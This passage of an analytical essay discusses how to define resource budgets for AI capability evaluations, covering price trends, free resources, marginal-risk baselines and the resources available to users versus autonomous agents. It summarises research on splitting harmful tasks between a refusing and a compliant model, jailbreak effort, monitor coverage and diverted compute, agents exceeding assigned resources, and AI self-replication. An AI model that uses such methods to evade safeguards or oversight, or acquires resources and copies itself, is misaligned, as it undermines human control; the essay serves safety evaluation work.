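Lenstra and Verheul nevertheless based their main recommendations on computation. They found that cost comparisons depended on subjective choices that change over time and considerably affect the result. One was the price of an ordinary PC, which newspapers advertised for between nothing and $450. At their assumed $100 for a stripped-down machine, computation on PCs cost about 2,600 times as much as the same amount on special hardware for searching DES keys. But one could argue that PCs cost an attacker nothing, because volunteers had lent theirs for large computations over the internet.

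This precedent supports using money as a measure of a budget, but gives little support for using it alone. Even the bracketed description of a machine needs a time limit and a year as well as a price.

### What money cannot buy

Some resources are not for sale to everyone. A hospital may share patient records only with approved researchers, export controls may keep certain chips from buyers in some countries, and a company may offer a risky feature only to customers whose identity it has checked. If the data in the invented project were restricted in this way, an unapproved buyer would be refused whether they offered $2,000 or $200,000. Theft, bribery or smuggling might still work, but they have no list price and may expose the attacker.

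A buyer may also have to wait for ordinary goods. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Someone with enough money to rent 10,000 GPUs may not find that many available immediately.

Spending more can't always make work go faster. A DES key search that would take one PC about 13,500 months would take 3,500 PCs about four months, because no processor has to wait for another. But when training a model, each update to the parameters starts from the result of the previous one, so the builder in the example can't necessarily replace one GPU running for 800 hours with 800 GPUs running for an hour. In biology, a larger budget doesn't make cells grow faster. What a builder can make with $10,000 therefore depends on whether they have a day or a year.

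Prices also depend on who is paying. A criminal who does the engineering alone, uses a stolen cloud account and copies the data illegally would pay only the $2,000 for tokens. A laboratory that pays its engineers $1,500 a day would spend $18,000 on the same project. A state may already own the computers and employ the engineers, so the project would add little to its spending. An evaluator who tests at market prices and stops at $2,000 would learn little about what this criminal could build, because the criminal's $2,000 pays for a project that costs $10,000 at market prices.

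Outsiders may not know a state's prices. Lenstra and Verheul recount that after Wiener presented his design at a conference, someone offered him a similar, five-year-old machine for 85 per cent of the cost.

Skill is hard to price for a different reason. An engineer's daily rate doesn't measure how much of a project's success depends on what the engineer knows. A beginner with Lukosiute's $760 and a free weekend might have made no progress with the biological model she adapted. The beginner could hire an expert, but would first have to recognise a good one and know what to ask for.

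### How fast prices fall

A fixed sum also buys more each year as models get cheaper. Researchers disagree about how much more, partly because they measure different prices.

Epoch AI took the scores that leading models had reached on six benchmarks and measured how quickly the price per token of matching each score fell. Depending on the score, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of about 50. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not continue.

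To find the price of running a whole benchmark, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used. For the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They say their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's because their data lack the earliest years of the market, they included nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and newer models use more tokens. For example, if the price per token falls by a factor of 50 but the new model needs five times as many tokens, the price of the task falls only by a factor of 10.

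Zhu's estimate is much lower. It compares the list prices of all kinds of models, not just the cheapest adequate ones, with a capability scale based on many benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. Half of the total fall came in two months, when new models went on sale, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026.

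For a budget, the price of a completed task would be more useful than the price of a token. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task but could not establish whether it had fallen, and withdrew the first version's result in a revision of the paper. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year. Zhu describes a 2026 Epoch AI study that tracks the cheapest way of completing tasks at a given level and found about the same result. Zhu's data can't confirm or refute that result, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models it is based on.

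The disagreement matters a great deal to anyone who sets a limit of $10,000:

| Annual fall in price | What $10,000 bought would have cost a year earlier | Two years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent (Zhu, per token) | $17,000 | $28,000 |
| Factor of 5 (Gundlach and colleagues, low) | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Factor of 10 (Gundlach and colleagues, high) | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Factor of 13 (Epoch AI, 2026) | $130,000 | $1.7 million |
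| Factor of 50 (Epoch AI, median per token) | $500,000 | $25 million |

No single row is right for every task. On a set of difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell by a factor of 1.7 a year for the lowest range of scores and by a factor of 31 a year for the highest. All these estimates come from benchmarks, and none measures the price of building a tool.

The table assumes that the builder spends the whole budget on using models. In the invented project, tokens account for only $2,000 of the $10,000 total. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the total would fall to $8,200. If the new models also made six of the eight engineering days unnecessary without using more tokens, the total would fall to $5,200. How quickly a limit goes out of date therefore depends on both the price of tokens and how much human work models can replace.

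The effect of falling prices also depends on whether the claim is about one model or about models in general. Zhu found that the list price of a given model fell by only about 7 per cent a year, and that the rest of the decline came from new models. A claim that GPT-5.4 can't build a certain tool for $10,000 is therefore unlikely to become false because GPT-5.4 gets cheaper. But a rule that no model on the market may be able to build it for $10,000 gets harder to satisfy each time a cheaper model is released.

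Meanwhile, the best performance available keeps getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of running the leading models on benchmarks rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. A talk titled *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes how this makes it harder to prepare for capabilities that will soon arrive. A $10,000 test may be too small to show what the newest model can do, although many people may soon be able to afford the same performance. One response is to spend more on the test than the attacker can spend today. If prices fall by a factor of 10 a year, a $100,000 test shows roughly what $10,000 will buy in a year.

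### Dates, physical units and separate limits

The simplest remedy is to date the sum, as in "$10,000 at the prices of 1 October 2026". If the price list is published, the sum keeps its meaning, and another laboratory can later repeat the test with the same quantities, whatever they cost by then. But once prices change, the sum no longer reflects what people can afford. A reader in 2028 who wants to know what $10,000 can buy will have to update the figure, and the table shows how uncertain that calculation is.

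Lenstra and Verheul built the updating into their method. They assumed that every ten years attackers' budgets would double and the price of computing would fall a hundredfold. The hardware for a one-day attack on a key of the recommended size would therefore cost at least $40 million in 1982 and $139 million in 2000, while the computation needed for the attack rose about 14,000-fold. At a tenfold fall per year, the price of a given level of AI performance drops a hundredfold in two years, so an AI budget set for a particular date needs much more frequent revision.

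Physical units such as GPU hours or arithmetic operations avoid the problem of changing prices. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use the number of operations in a model's training to decide which models need closer scrutiny. Developers can calculate this number easily, and a company that rents out the computers can confirm it without revealing the developer's secrets. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. An A100, an older data-centre GPU, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so roughly 1,000 of them would take a year to reach the threshold.

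That figure stays the same when GPUs get cheaper, but more people can afford it. Heim and Koessler expect regulators to revise such thresholds for this reason, and because better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations. Official advice on cryptographic keys also uses physical units and applies to stated periods. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists a minimum of 112 bits from the US standards agency NIST for 2019 to 2030, and 128 bits from its German counterpart, the BSI, for 2023 to 2026.

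For tool-building, what a budget counts matters as much as its unit. Heim and Koessler would count only a model's main training run and leave out fine-tuning, which usually takes about 1 per cent as much computation. This makes sense for identifying large models, but someone who builds a tool by fine-tuning an existing model would appear to have used no computation.

A budget in physical units also lacks the common measure that made money attractive. It becomes a list of GPU hours, tokens and working days, with no exchange rate between them. The units are also less uniform than they look, since a token from Astra and a token from a small model on a home computer represent very different amounts of work.

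A third option is to measure whatever the builder can buy in money and set separate limits on the rest. A budget might allow $10,000 (at 1 October 2026 prices), 30 days, and one software engineer with no training in biology, but no controlled data or accounts that require an identity check. The builder can still trade GPU time for engineering, but can't use money to get around the other limits. Goemans and colleagues' template already lists time alongside money.

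If a budget includes conditions as well as an amount of money, it is no longer a single number, and some budgets can no longer be ranked against each other. Each added condition also gives a developer another way to choose a test that the model will fail. For example, a claim that assumes no access to controlled data doesn't apply to someone who has stolen the data. If evaluators doubt that a restriction will hold, they can repeat the test with the restricted resource and publish both results.

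For inability claims, this loss is worth accepting, because a limit in dollars alone can give a badly wrong estimate of what a particular attacker can do. Evaluators should also publish the quantities behind the dollar total. Anyone who knows that a project took 800 GPU hours, 600 million tokens of a named model, eight days of engineering and one data licence can work out what it would cost a different builder, or the same builder two years later.

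## Whether open models, public data and existing tools count as free

Under the budgeted definition, free resources such as open-weight models and public datasets don't count against a builder's budget, even though somebody paid to make them, often far more than the builder will spend. An evaluator who leaves out that expense will find that small budgets achieve a great deal, but they would achieve almost nothing if they had to cover it.

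### Three ways to charge

An evaluator could charge the builder nothing for an existing resource, the cost of obtaining and running it, or the cost of making it again. These amounts can differ by billions of dollars. Righetti and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The model learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that anyone can download for free, but that scientists built over decades at a cost of about $12 billion.

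Training a similar model in 2026 therefore costs about $50,000 in computing if the data are free. If the budget must also cover obtaining the data, it has to include some storage and the working hours of a person who can prepare them. If it must cover making the data again, the total rises to about $12 billion, or 240,000 times as much. That exceeds even the $1 billion available to the state in Goemans and colleagues' template.

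The main problem with counting the cost of making everything again is that a real attacker doesn't pay it. A claim that a model can't do something doesn't apply to a person who can download the data in an afternoon if the claim assumes a $12 billion expense. Counting the full cost may still seem fairest to someone who wants to know how much of an achievement is the agent's own, but it is hard to say where to stop, since remaking the protein data would take laboratory instruments that somebody else designed.

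Counting a resource against the limit does make sense when an attacker can't obtain it. When Lukosiute adapted a biological model with Claude Code, the researchers whose work she was repeating had deliberately withheld their dataset. Claude Code assembled a similar one from public sources that same weekend, so withholding the data gave little protection. Data from new laboratory experiments are harder to replace. Righetti and colleagues therefore want only approved users to have access to especially worrying new datasets, which would then no longer count as free.

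For everything else, it is best to count what the builder has to spend to obtain and run the resource. This is close to zero for a small program like Stockfish. A large open-weight model is also free to download, but may need several data-centre GPUs to run. The builder also has to find the right tool. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that malicious users may not know which available model would help them most, and may find an open model harder to use than a commercial one.

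### Models that achieve more together

If the builder can use other models, testing one model alone can give the wrong answer. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied an attacker who can use several models and choose each prompt after seeing the earlier outputs. In their experiments, a strong commercial model refused harmful requests, while a weaker open model complied but often lacked the skill to carry them out. Many harmful tasks consist of a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. The attacker can give the difficult part to the strong model and the easy part to the weak one.

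They tried this on four kinds of task: writing code with a deliberate security flaw, making sexually explicit images, writing hacking scripts and writing manipulative tweets. In all four, combinations succeeded much more often than either model alone. These are the success rates for flawed code, over 300 test cases:

| Open model | Best result alone | Together with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% |
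| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone. Jones and colleagues also had single models do both parts of the task, which helped little or not at all, so most of the gain came from combining different models. The exact rates may be somewhat unreliable because a language model wrote the test questions and another, GPT-4, graded the answers. The models are also old, and success rates generally rose with the strength of both models in a pair, so newer ones might do better.

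An evaluator who tested only Llama 2 70B could have correctly reported that it almost never managed the task. But that report would have misled anyone worried about an attacker who also had a paid Anthropic account. A list of the builder's resources should therefore include commercial models at their usual price as well as free ones.

Jones and colleagues also had to exclude attackers who supply the answer themselves as advice, so they considered attackers who must choose an automatic procedure beforehand or who want something a person could not produce.

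In later work on release decisions, Williams and colleagues cite the result as a reason to think that a second risky model may add risk even when one is already available, since the two may have complementary strengths. Lukosiute's later biology experiment also combined two models, but Claude Code didn't refuse any of her requests, so she didn't need to divide up the work to hide its purpose.

### The difference a model makes

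Many researchers would object that a safety assessment should count only what a model adds to the resources people already have. This is usually called marginal risk, the difference in risk relative to a baseline. Jones and colleagues cite Kapoor, Bommasani and co-authors, who argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that developers should assess models this way. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model, and likens its approach to NIST's guidance on the misuse of AI models.

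CSIS compares an actor's resources to a ladder that is already partly built. A model that explains uranium enrichment adds a rung, but a person without centrifuges or uranium still can't reach the top. The same explanation might matter more to a state with a nuclear industry.

For a given actor, budget, date and list of available resources, let *N* be the set of tasks the actor can accomplish without the model, and *W* the set they can accomplish with it. *N* is the no-model baseline, and the model's contribution is the set of tasks in *W* but not in *N*. *W* contains all of *N*, because the actor can always leave the model unused.

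A chess engine rated 1900 belongs to both sets, since anyone can download Stockfish. GPT-5.4's contribution therefore doesn't include such an engine, although the model can build one. A developer may have good reason to release a model because it adds nothing to what people can already get, but should not present this as evidence that the model can't build the engine.

Charging for everything as if it were new can also hide what an agent contributes. Suppose a beginner with $100,000 can train a protein model with an agent's help but not alone. If the Protein Data Bank counts as free, the task belongs to *W* and not to *N*, so comparing the two sets shows the agent's contribution. If the budget has to cover the data's $12 billion cost, the task belongs to neither set, and the agent appears to contribute nothing even though the beginner could not have built the model without it.

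Comparing sets of tasks can miss changes in the chance of success. If the definition requires a success probability of *p* = 0.9, a model that raises an attacker's chance from 10 to 60 per cent adds no task to *W*, but it makes the attacker more dangerous. Evaluators should compare the probabilities too.

Some experiments compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. In one that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 per cent of the model group would have, and if only 2 per cent had, about 9 per cent would have. In a separate trial of laboratory work with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant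 effect on completing a series of steps. A model may therefore help people write a protocol without helping them much to carry it out.

The odds example also shows why a ratio alone is hard to interpret. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 per cent more from shark attacks. It favours using marginal risk for existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for dangers that AI would create.

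Nobody can run a trial to find out how often terrorists would succeed without a model, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates such baselines from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement. An estimate of the model's contribution can be no more reliable than the baseline. Often there is no estimate at all because, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open models still make no systematic comparison with existing tools.

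### Small additions and a growing total

The result also depends on whether the baseline includes earlier AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently state which one they use.

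Suppose a certain attacker has a 5 per cent chance of success without AI. A rule allows each new model to add at most 3 percentage points, and each release adds 2:

| Release | Attacker's chance | Added since the previous release | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 9% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 11% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 13% | 2 points | 8 points |
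| Fifth | 15% | 2 points | 10 points |

Every release passes if the evaluator compares it with the one before, even though the attacker's chance triples overall. Only the first would pass a comparison with the pre-AI baseline. A rule that allowed each release to raise the risk by a percentage of the current level would be worse because the increases compound, so ten increases of 10 per cent would multiply the risk by about 2.6. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth and describes judging an open model against the developer's previous open model as a "slippery slope".

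A developer that includes its own earlier release in the baseline benefits from having made the world riskier. If its last model gave attackers considerable help, its next model can give them the same help and count as harmless. Including the earlier model is especially hard to justify if it runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer could withdraw it. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so including that model is at least realistic, but the comparison still doesn't show that the current risk is acceptable.

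Comparing a model with its competitors causes a related problem. Meta's 2025 framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would meet that condition, even though the catastrophe would have been impossible if neither company had released its model. Williams and colleagues compare this to a person who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could claim that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all the owners liable.

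In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted at least six companies whose safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Williams and colleagues feared that this would let the least careful company set the standard for the others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score for letting such comparisons justify releasing a model.

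OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) used both kinds of baseline. Its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons compared a novice using the model with one who had unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. But if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own, provided it confirmed that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announced the change and remained more protective than the other developer.

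A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. Over time, more models will exceed what people could do with 2021 tools, including models much weaker than those anyone can already download. Withholding one of these weaker models would deny people its benefits without making attacks harder. Developers therefore need both an up-to-date baseline, to show what a release adds, and a fixed one, to show how far total capability has risen. When the total is too high but each new model adds almost nothing, one developer's restraint won't bring it down, and the remedy has to cover many developers or the tools already available.

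### Why the list needs a date

The resources available to a builder change quickly. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. On its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the gap was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points.

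For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. In November 2025 an attacker who wanted a model of about this strength had to use a service that a company could monitor, but by April 2026 they could run one privately.

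Four months is an average lag for general capability, and the lag can vary by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. An evaluator concerned with a particular attack would have to measure the lag on related tasks.

If an evaluator lists only "open models available to the public", the list will soon be out of date. The evaluator should date the list, name the strongest models and tools on it, and say whether the test agent could use them. Otherwise, another laboratory that repeats the test six months later may get a different result and not know whether the first laboratory made a mistake.

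### When someone else publishes a tool

Suppose a developer shows in January that an amateur with $1,000 can't build a certain attack tool using the developer's model. In June, a university group publishes most of the tool's parts for unrelated reasons, and the model can now write the rest for $300. The model hasn't changed, but it can now build the tool within the $1,000 budget.

A claim that the model can't build the tool for $1,000 "with the free resources of 1 January" would still be true in June. But it would no longer support keeping the model on the market, because attackers can use the resources available in June. Without the date, the claim would now be false. The January test was correct either way, but the developer would be wrong to keep relying on it.

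A new publication can also raise or lower the model's contribution. If the university group had published the whole tool, amateurs wouldn't need the model, and its contribution to this task would fall to zero. If the group had published only parts that amateurs can't assemble alone, the contribution would rise. Similarly, new open models reduce a closed model's contribution when they can replace it, and make it more dangerous when the two work well together, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

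Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use, since any new release could create a new risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes explicit triggers for new evaluations. Sensible triggers would include the release of an open model stronger than any on the dated list, or of a tool that performs a difficult step in the threat model. If the result is bad and the model is hosted, the developer can restrict access or add safeguards.

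The developer of an open-weight model has no such second chance, so it has to consider future resources before the release. One way is to let the test agent use the best closed models, even if the attackers in the threat model can't. If the four-month lag persists, this gives a rough idea of what people could do with open models about four months later. It doesn't show what they could do in the years after that, when copies of the released model will still be in circulation.

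Specialised tools are harder to anticipate, because an index of general models doesn't track them. Their developers often provide little information about the risks. Righetti and colleagues report that over 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to test biological AI models for safety before releasing them openly, but that developers have done so for fewer than 2.5 per cent of releases. Evaluators who add one of these models to the list of free resources will usually have to find out for themselves what it makes possible.

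## Whether the resources belong to a user or to the AI system

Every builder with internet access can use the same dated list of free resources, but the rest of the budget depends on who the builder is. The builders discussed so far have mostly been people using a model, such as Hogarth with his home computer or the data analyst in Goemans and colleagues' template, who has $1,000 and several weeks. Other threat models describe an AI system that acts on its own, towards a goal that no user or developer gave it. Such a system has no savings or premises, but it may already be running on a company's computers with the company's permissions.

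*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats non-experts, experts and agents outside human control as separate parts of the biological threat. The Forum adds that current risk assessments often concentrate on how people use AI. It also makes sense to consider users' budgets separately from AI systems' budgets, because a user's budget is larger in some respects and smaller in others.

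### What each of them starts with

One Anthropic research project shows the resources a company may give its agents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended AI safety problem and shared their findings in a common forum. They used 800 hours in total and roughly $18,000 of compute, and closed 97 per cent of the performance gap they had been set. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of it in a week.

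The table compares what such agents might have with what a malicious user might have. Apart from Hogarth's computer, the cases are invented.

| Resource | Malicious user | AI system acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A home computer with one graphics card, like Hogarth's | The processors a company has set aside for the agent's research task |
| Data | A stolen copy of a bank's technical manuals | The private source code an agent reads while fixing bugs |
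| Labour | A programmer hired for a week at $500 a day | Eight more copies of the same agent |
| Time | Every weekend for a year | The four days before a scheduled run ends |
| Access | A rented workshop | A login to the company's cloud account |

Compute and labour are separate resources for a user but nearly the same for an AI system, which gets more labour by running more copies of itself. The nine agents' 800 hours equal 20 forty-hour weeks, although an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a person's.

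Skill affects how much a user can do with a given amount of compute. The UK's AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffolding of an agent for cyber tasks, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The improved agent reached a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the tokens a basic version needed. A user who can't do this work would need nearly eight times as many tokens for the same result. Agents inside a laboratory probably start with scaffolding that professionals have already improved.

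A user's main advantage over an AI system is having a legal identity and a body, which let them open a bank account, sign a lease and carry out a physical experiment. A user can also put a project aside for a month and come back to it, while an agent's work usually stops when its operator ends the run.

The user of a commercial model has to get past its safeguards, and the time this takes counts toward the user's resources. AISI tested two models released six months apart, looking for a way to make each answer a wide range of forbidden biological questions. An expert needed 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for the other. An AI system already pursuing a harmful goal doesn't need to overcome a model's refusals, though a monitor may still stop it.

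Access to data and tools can also favour either the user or the AI system. Some developers of biological AI tools withhold part of what others would need to reproduce them, sometimes to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents can rebuild such tools from the limited information available. An outside user would have to rebuild the tool in this way, whereas an agent used by the tool's developer might already have the files. But an agent without an internet connection can't download even the resources that count as free for everyone else.

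### A million dollars of compute

Suppose someone could build a dangerous tool with $1 million of compute and nothing else that is hard to get. The data analyst has $1,000, a thousandth of that. Anthropic's nine-agent project cost about $22.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, $1,000 would pay for about 44 hours of one agent's work, and $1 million would pay for about 44,000.

44,000 agent-hours is not much inside a large laboratory. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers the work the company's agents do, how it oversees them and how it divides its compute. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Together they would work 44,000 hours in about an hour and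 a half. Most of them may use much less compute than the agents in the research project did, but even at a tenth of that rate they would use $1 million of compute in about 15 hours.

No single agent controls that total, and nearly all of it is spent on work that people have asked for. The relevant amount is what agents could divert to another purpose before anyone stopped them. If one agent in a thousand were working on something else, those 30 agents would use $1 million of compute in about two months at the research project's rate, or in about 20 months at a tenth of that rate. A small fraction of a laboratory's agents could therefore build a tool that is far too expensive for the data analyst, provided that nobody noticed.

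Anthropic looks for such behaviour with an automated monitor that checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August the monitor blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, another system examines the agents' activity afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these go to people. Monitoring reduces what agents could divert, but these figures don't show by how much, because some of the blocked actions may have been harmless and the number of harmful actions missed is unknown.

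Agents also have to be able to use the compute. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents left more than half of their model budget unspent and produced poor papers. Anthropic says Claude is not fully autonomous in any of the work the company measured. In November 2026, AISI's *Technical primer* described a similar situation across AI companies, where agents write code and run experiments while people set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

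ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, which examined Anthropic's research from the inside, found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The article also quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If so, an AI system with enough compute to train a powerful new model might still fail to do it.

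Only people with access to an AI laboratory can say what resources its agents could reach, so outsiders can't easily check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. By contrast, anyone can estimate a lone user's budget from public prices.

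A user may also be able to build a tool that an AI system could not build alone. Suppose a different tool costs only $2,000, but someone has to rent a workshop and spend three months testing physical parts. A patient user could do this, but a thousand agents with $1 million of compute would have to find a person or an automated laboratory to do the physical work. The Frontier Model Forum expects such work to become easier to arrange as more biological laboratories become automated and accept outside jobs.

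A developer that tests a model with a single user's resources therefore learns little about whether it's safe to run thousands of copies inside the company. This matters before public release, since a company may use a model internally first.

### Budgets on paper and in practice

A developer can set an agent's budget exactly by limiting its processors, spending and permissions, but agents don't always stay within their budgets. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions an episode in July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond the resources assigned to them.

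AISI has found smaller departures from the rules in its own tests. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. The conditions were deliberately permissive, so the results don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, but they do show that evaluators should check what an agent used before reporting that it built something within a budget.

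### Resources that bring in more resources

An AI system may also acquire resources by legitimate means, for instance by selling its work. Suppose it starts with a budget *B*, and every dollar it spends brings in *m* dollars, which it spends in turn. Its total spending is

*B* + *mB* + *m*²*B* + … = *B*/(1 − *m*), if *m* is less than 1.

With *B* = $1,000 and *m* = 0.6, the system spends $1,000, then $600, then $360 and so on, for a total of $2,500. If each dollar spent brings in more than a dollar, the total grows without limit, however small the starting budget.

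This formula assumes that the same spending both builds the tool and brings in money, which could happen if the agent sold an early version of a program to pay for the next one. If earning money is a separate activity that returns only 60 cents on the dollar, the agent could build more by skipping it and spending the whole $1,000 on the tool. If the activity returns more than a dollar for each dollar spent, the agent could build more by earning first.

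How quickly it could reach a large sum depends on the return and on how long each round of earning takes. If a round takes a week and the agent reinvests everything, it would need this long to turn $1,000 into $1 million:

| Return on each dollar per week | Weeks needed |
|---|---|
| $1.05 | 142 |
| $1.20 | 38 |
| $1.50 | 18 |
| $2.00 | 10 |

The time limit in the budget matters a lot here. An agent with a return of $1.20 falls far short of $1 million in a month but passes it within nine. In practice, the return would probably fall as the agent grew, because demand for any one service is limited. Larger sums would also attract attention from banks, tax authorities and competitors.

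An average return above a dollar doesn't guarantee growth either. Suppose an agent stakes all its money each week, with a 60 per cent chance of doubling it and a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. The average return is $1.20 per dollar staked, but the chance of winning ten times in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent, so nearly every such agent goes broke. Yet among 1,000 copies, each with its own money and independent luck, about six would pass $1 million. An agent that staked less each week would be more likely to survive. Evaluators would therefore need to know the average return, how much returns vary, and how many copies are running.

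### What tests of acquiring resources have found

The budget of an autonomous system depends on another capability, the ability to acquire resources. If a developer bases an inability claim on the assumption that the system will have no more than $1,000, the developer needs separate evidence that it can't get more.

AISI has collected some evidence with RepliBench (2025), 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to self-replicate, meaning to set up working copies of itself on other computers. The tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. All the tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, run in controlled settings.

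In the latest results, AISI reports on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models did best at obtaining compute and money, which come early in the process. They did worse at copying themselves onto new computers and keeping access to those computers.

A real attempt would have to get through every stage undetected. If each of four stages had an independent 60 per cent chance of success, an attempt would succeed about 13 per cent of the time. That might be enough for a system that could try again, but a failed identity check or a suspicious payment could alert someone. AISI judged that the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

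RepliBench gives no estimate of *m*. Buying compute in a simulation shows only that a model can spend money, and a success rate on earning tasks doesn't measure earnings after costs. To estimate *m*, evaluators could supervise an agent doing lawful paid work and record everything it earned and spent, including its running costs. They would also have to account for any help from people, since an agent whose supervisor finds the customers hasn't shown that it can find them itself.

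Newer models are better at combining the steps of replication. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), working at Anthropic, found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Soon afterwards, such models might be able to spread across cheap household devices, with no central point where anyone could shut them all down.

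A system that replicates in this way acquires compute without earning money, but the growth condition still applies. If each copy produces 0.6 further copies on average before someone removes it, one copy leads to an expected total of 2.5, including the first, and the spread dies out. If each produces more than one, the number can keep growing. Zhou and Freeman expect copies on household devices to take days to double. If they doubled every five days when nobody removed any, one copy would become about 4,000 in two months. The number would shrink if people removed copies after less than a week on average.

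Four thousand copies might still be bad at building tools, because each would be a small model on a slow device and they would have to coordinate over ordinary internet connections. A growing number of copies doesn't show that the system can build a tool that needs $1 million of computation on data-centre GPUs. An evaluator would need to measure how much useful work the copies could do together.

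### When users and agents pool their resources

The two budgets can also combine. If a user gives an agent $1,000 and tells it to build something, this is ordinary misuse, and the user's budget applies. But if the agent can reliably turn a dollar into $1.20 each week, the user can spend more than $1,000, so the agent's ability to acquire resources is also relevant to claims about users.

A user can also provide what an agent would find hardest to get. Suppose a project requires a verified bank account and 2,000 hours of skilled programming. The user has the account but can't program, and the agent can program but would fail the bank's identity check. Neither could finish the project alone, so each would fail if tested separately. Jones and colleagues found something similar when they combined models with different strengths, though in this example one of the partners is a person.

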